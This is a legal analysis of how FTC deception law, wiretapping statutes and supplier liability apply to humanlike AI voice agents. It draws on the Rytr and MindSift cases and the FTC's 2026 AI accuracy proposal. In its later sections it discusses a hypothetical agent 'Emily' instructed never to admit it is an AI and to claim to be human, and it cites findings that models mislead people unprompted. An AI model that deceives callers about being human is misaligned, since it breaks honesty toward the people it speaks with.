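Wiretapping law may let callers sue a vendor directly. California's law against listening in on calls without consent allows people to claim $5,000 per violation. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer who had phoned Domino's to order a pizza sued ConverseNow, whose AI handled the call. She argued that the company was an outsider to the conversation because it could use what it heard to improve its own products. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed the suit to continue.

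Such a claim doesn't depend on how human the agent sounds, but humanlike cues would make it harder for a vendor to argue that the customer consented. A customer who thinks a Domino's employee has answered is unlikely to suspect that another company is listening.

Callers can't do the same under California's bot law, because private citizens can't enforce it. None of the cases above decided whether it is deceptive to give software human hesitations or a fake office.

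### When is a supplier liable for its customer's deception?

Under a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, a company can violate Section 5 by supplying others with the tools to deceive, even if it doesn't deceive consumers itself. The doctrine is decades old, and the FTC has recently applied it to AI with contradictory results.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of giving its users the means to deceive people with fake customer reviews. It also called the review service unfair. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC canceled the ban. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first step in carrying out a White House plan for the agency to reconsider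 orders that burden AI innovation.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency listed three situations in which it or the courts have held suppliers responsible:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

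The FTC found that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr hadn't written deceptive marketing material itself, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC had never alleged that anyone published them, let alone that Rytr knew or should have known that users were deceiving people with them. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

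Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* says the decision largely rejects liability for neutral toolmakers. That is a fair reading, but the decision is a weak precedent because Rytr agreed to it, nobody argued the other side, and no court reviewed it. A later FTC could return to the earlier view, and a state attorney general enforcing state law doesn't have to follow the decision.

Ferguson's pencil comparison also works poorly for voice agents. Unlike a pencil maker, who never sees what customers write, many vendors run their customers' calls on their own computers and keep the transcripts, so they can find out exactly what an agent told people.

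### MindSift's ghostwritten answers

Five months after it canceled Rytr's order, the FTC used the doctrine against two small marketing companies, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. They sold a service called Active Listening, which supposedly found customers for local businesses by overhearing conversations through phones and other smart devices. The companies were actually buying lists of email addresses and reselling them at a large markup, and the service didn't listen to anything.

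A bigger company, Cox Media Group, resold the service to its own customers. The FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift alleges that the firm gave Cox marketing lines such as "Where do you want us to listen?" and ghostwrote replies to skeptical customers. The FTC charged MindSift with making false claims of its own and, separately, with giving Cox the means to deceive.

Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the two suppliers $25,000 each, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* (2026). The FTC made the settlements final in August 2026. The outcome suggests that a business can't avoid liability by showing that its supplier wrote the misleading words, and that the supplier can be liable too.

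MindSift's conduct fits the doctrine much better than Rytr's because MindSift wrote the false message itself. Rytr's software produced text only after a user asked for it, and the user decided whether to publish it.

### The vendor, the deployer and the model maker

Suppose the warranty company's agent phones Ana, calling itself Emily and playing office noise, without disclosing that it is an AI. The company chose the noise from a vendor's menu, and the vendor uses another company's speech model. If the call is deceptive, the warranty company is the obvious defendant, because it is selling to Ana. The company couldn't defend itself by saying it hadn't noticed the noise, since Section 5 doesn't require intent.

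The vendor can't be liable for supplying the means to deceive unless the call is deceptive. If it is, the FTC could compare the office track to MindSift's marketing copy, because the vendor recorded or bought the sound and Ana heard it exactly as supplied. The vendor could answer that MindSift's words were false wherever Cox used them, whereas office noise does much less to mislead someone who has just heard that the caller is an AI. That is a good answer for a recording of ringing phones but a poor one for a ready-made greeting such as "This is Emily at the front desk", which is false as soon as an agent speaks it.

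The FTC would struggle to show that fillers or background noise are inherently deceptive. They have honest uses, such as covering a delay. Even recorded office noise could be harmless on a call where everyone knows an AI is speaking. After Rytr, one legitimate use may be enough to defeat a claim of inherent deception.

The vendor's knowledge is a more promising basis for liability, and its own advertising may help to prove it. Frontdesk, for example, advertises its background noise as a way to suggest a live person. A vendor that sells a sound for that purpose can hardly say it didn't expect customers to use it that way. The FTC relied on much weaker evidence against Rytr, showing only that some users had generated a suspicious number of reviews.

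But an advertisement doesn't show what a particular customer did. The warranty company might have bought the noise but still disclosed the AI in its greeting. The FTC would want to show that the vendor knew, or had reason to know, that the company wasn't disclosing the AI. Evidence could include the agent's instructions, call transcripts, or a support ticket in which the company asked how to make Emily say yes when people ask whether she is real.

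| What the vendor did | What it helps to prove | Likely value to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Offered an office track among other sounds | That deception was possible | Low |
| Advertised the track as suggesting a live person | That it expected the sound to mislead callers | Moderate |
| Turned the track on by default | That the vendor, not the deployer, chose the sound | Moderate |
| Wrote a greeting that gives the agent a human job | That it supplied the false words | High |
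| Helped a customer conceal that the agent was an AI | That it knew what this customer was doing | High |

Monitoring customers is responsible, but it can work against a vendor, because a vendor that monitors can't easily claim ignorance of what its customers' agents say. Bland, for example, has said that it monitors how customers use its platform. This risk may discourage vendors from monitoring, but not looking gives them only limited protection. Under the words "reason to know", obvious warning signs can count against a company that ignored them.

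The Telemarketing Sales Rule similarly bans giving substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule, including the ban on false statements. The FTC could use this provision against a vendor that kept serving the warranty company after learning that Emily told customers she was human.

If the vendor switched on the noise by default, the FTC might not need the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine. A deployer that never opened the settings didn't decide to play fake office noise to Ana, so the FTC could accuse the vendor directly of a deceptive practice. The vendor would reply that it never dealt with Ana and that the call went out in its customer's name. That argument might succeed, but it would be weakened by the fact that the vendor chose the recording, mixed it into the call and charged by the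 minute.

The maker of the speech model has the best defense. A model that can say "mm" or breathe before a sentence has many uses, from audiobooks to language lessons, much like Ferguson's pencil, and its maker may know nothing about the warranty company. Knowing in general that some customers will misuse the model is probably not enough to make the maker liable, because the FTC faulted the complaint against Rytr for failing to link the tool to an actual violation.

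The *RealityTest* results show that a model may mislead people even if the deployer never asks it to, so model developers have reason to know of this risk. The FTC would still have to connect that general risk to a particular customer, unless it charged the developer with misleading customers by advertising the model as honest.

A vendor can reduce its risk without removing any cues. It can leave office noise off by default, describe it as a way to avoid dead silence, require customers to disclose the AI at the start of the call, and close the accounts of those who don't. If a customer then secretly removed the disclosure from the greeting, the vendor would look much more like Rytr than MindSift. But the requirement would do little to protect the vendor if its salespeople were telling customers how much better undisclosed calls perform.

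### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory under which a designer could be liable for its own choices, whatever its customers did with the product. The theory appears in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which deals with companies that market AI systems. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that when these companies advertise their systems as giving the best answer possible, they lead people to expect that a system will pursue the user's objectives. If a company then secretly steers the system toward some other objective, the FTC would treat this as deception.

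Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes, known as hallucinations, would not count as deception, because they result from the technology's limits rather than a decision to mislead. A company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they happen.

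Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as extending the law of deception from claims about AI products to the way companies design and optimize models. The proposal is in tension with the Rytr decision, in which the same FTC warned against burdening AI companies. The two positions are consistent only if what matters is who decided to mislead people. Rytr's users would have written the prompts for any false reviews, whereas a developer that secretly skews its model has made that decision itself.

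A company could avoid liability through disclosure. In a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC says the company must make clear that it is prioritizing objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. Arnold & Porter note that a single disclosure might not be enough if it is buried in the terms of service or if later marketing obscures it.

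The FTC took a similarly strict view of fine print in the Active Listening cases. The sellers claimed that people who accepted an app's terms had agreed to let their devices listen. The FTC answered that clicking through mandatory terms isn't consent to something so invasive. It would likely say the same to a deployer that mentions its voice agent only in its terms of service.

### Could the proposal override state disclosure laws?

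In Executive Order 14365, President Trump ordered the FTC to write the statement, and state AI laws are one of its main targets. The FTC argues that a company can't excuse a hidden distortion by pointing to a state law that required it. It also argues that Section 5 overrides conflicting state laws even though Congress never expressly said so, which lawyers call implied preemption. Its example is Colorado's AI act, which the FTC says appears to pressure companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives.

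This argument poses little threat to laws like Maine's, because an agent that says "I'm an AI" is telling the truth, so a business can obey the law without deceiving anyone. Arnold & Porter think that state transparency laws can arguably coexist with Section 5, although the FTC might claim that some state laws obstruct federal policy even without contradicting it. Telling Ana that Emily is an AI seems unlikely to obstruct a federal ban on deception.

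Critics deny that the FTC has this power. Three advocacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal. In their joint comment, published by EFF (2026), they argue that the FTC can't override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. They also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would make it easier for officials to put improper pressure on AI companies.

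Other critics object to the proposal's idea of accuracy. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), ZwillGen says the proposal rests on a misunderstanding of how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that efforts to remove bias make a system less accurate.

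These objections are strong when the accurate answer is in dispute, as it often is in politics or in predictions about who will repay a loan. They are much weaker when the question is whether a caller is human, because that question has a definite answer, the deployer knows it, and a regulator can check it without taking a view on ideology.

Public comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC appears not to have adopted a final statement since. Even if it did, one would only explain how the agency reads Section 5. The FTC would still have to prove a material deception in each case, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out in its comment.

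### Would the proposal reach humanlike cues?

Parts of the proposal seem to fit Emily well. Somebody deliberately designed her to hesitate over prices she already had, for a purpose Ana doesn't know about. The FTC also considers people other than the customers who buy an AI system. According to Arnold & Porter, a company may have to make disclosures to others it uses the system on, such as its employees. That group could include someone who answers a voice agent's call.

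But the theory depends on what people expect from AI, and Ana doesn't know that Emily is an AI, so she can't be relying on advertisements that promise accurate answers from a chatbot. She probably thinks she is talking to a saleswoman, and she expects a saleswoman to want the sale. The theory may protect her less when the imitation is more convincing, which is the opposite of what a rule about humanlike cues should do.

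It is also unclear whose objectives count. The FTC is concerned with systems that secretly depart from what their users want. The warranty company is the vendor's customer, and it wanted an agent that sounds human and sells warranties. If the company is the user, the agent does what its user wants. To apply this concern to the humanlike cues, the FTC would have to treat Ana as a user with objectives of her own. That is easier if she calls the company with a question than if the company calls her with an offer.

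The FTC would therefore do better to rely on older cases when challenging an "um" or background office noise. *Colgate-Palmolive* and the dispute over simulated wood show that a design can mislead without false words, and neither depends on what people expect from AI.

The proposal fits best when Ana asks whether Emily is human and the agent's instructions say "Never say you are AI". Ana has asked a factual question, and somebody has deliberately steered the system away from the true answer. If Emily says yes, that is an express false claim, and the FTC hardly needs a new theory to prove deception. But the proposal could strengthen the FTC's case against a vendor that put the instruction in its standard template, because the vendor would have done the steering. The model maker could use the same reasoning in its defense, since its model did what the customer asked.
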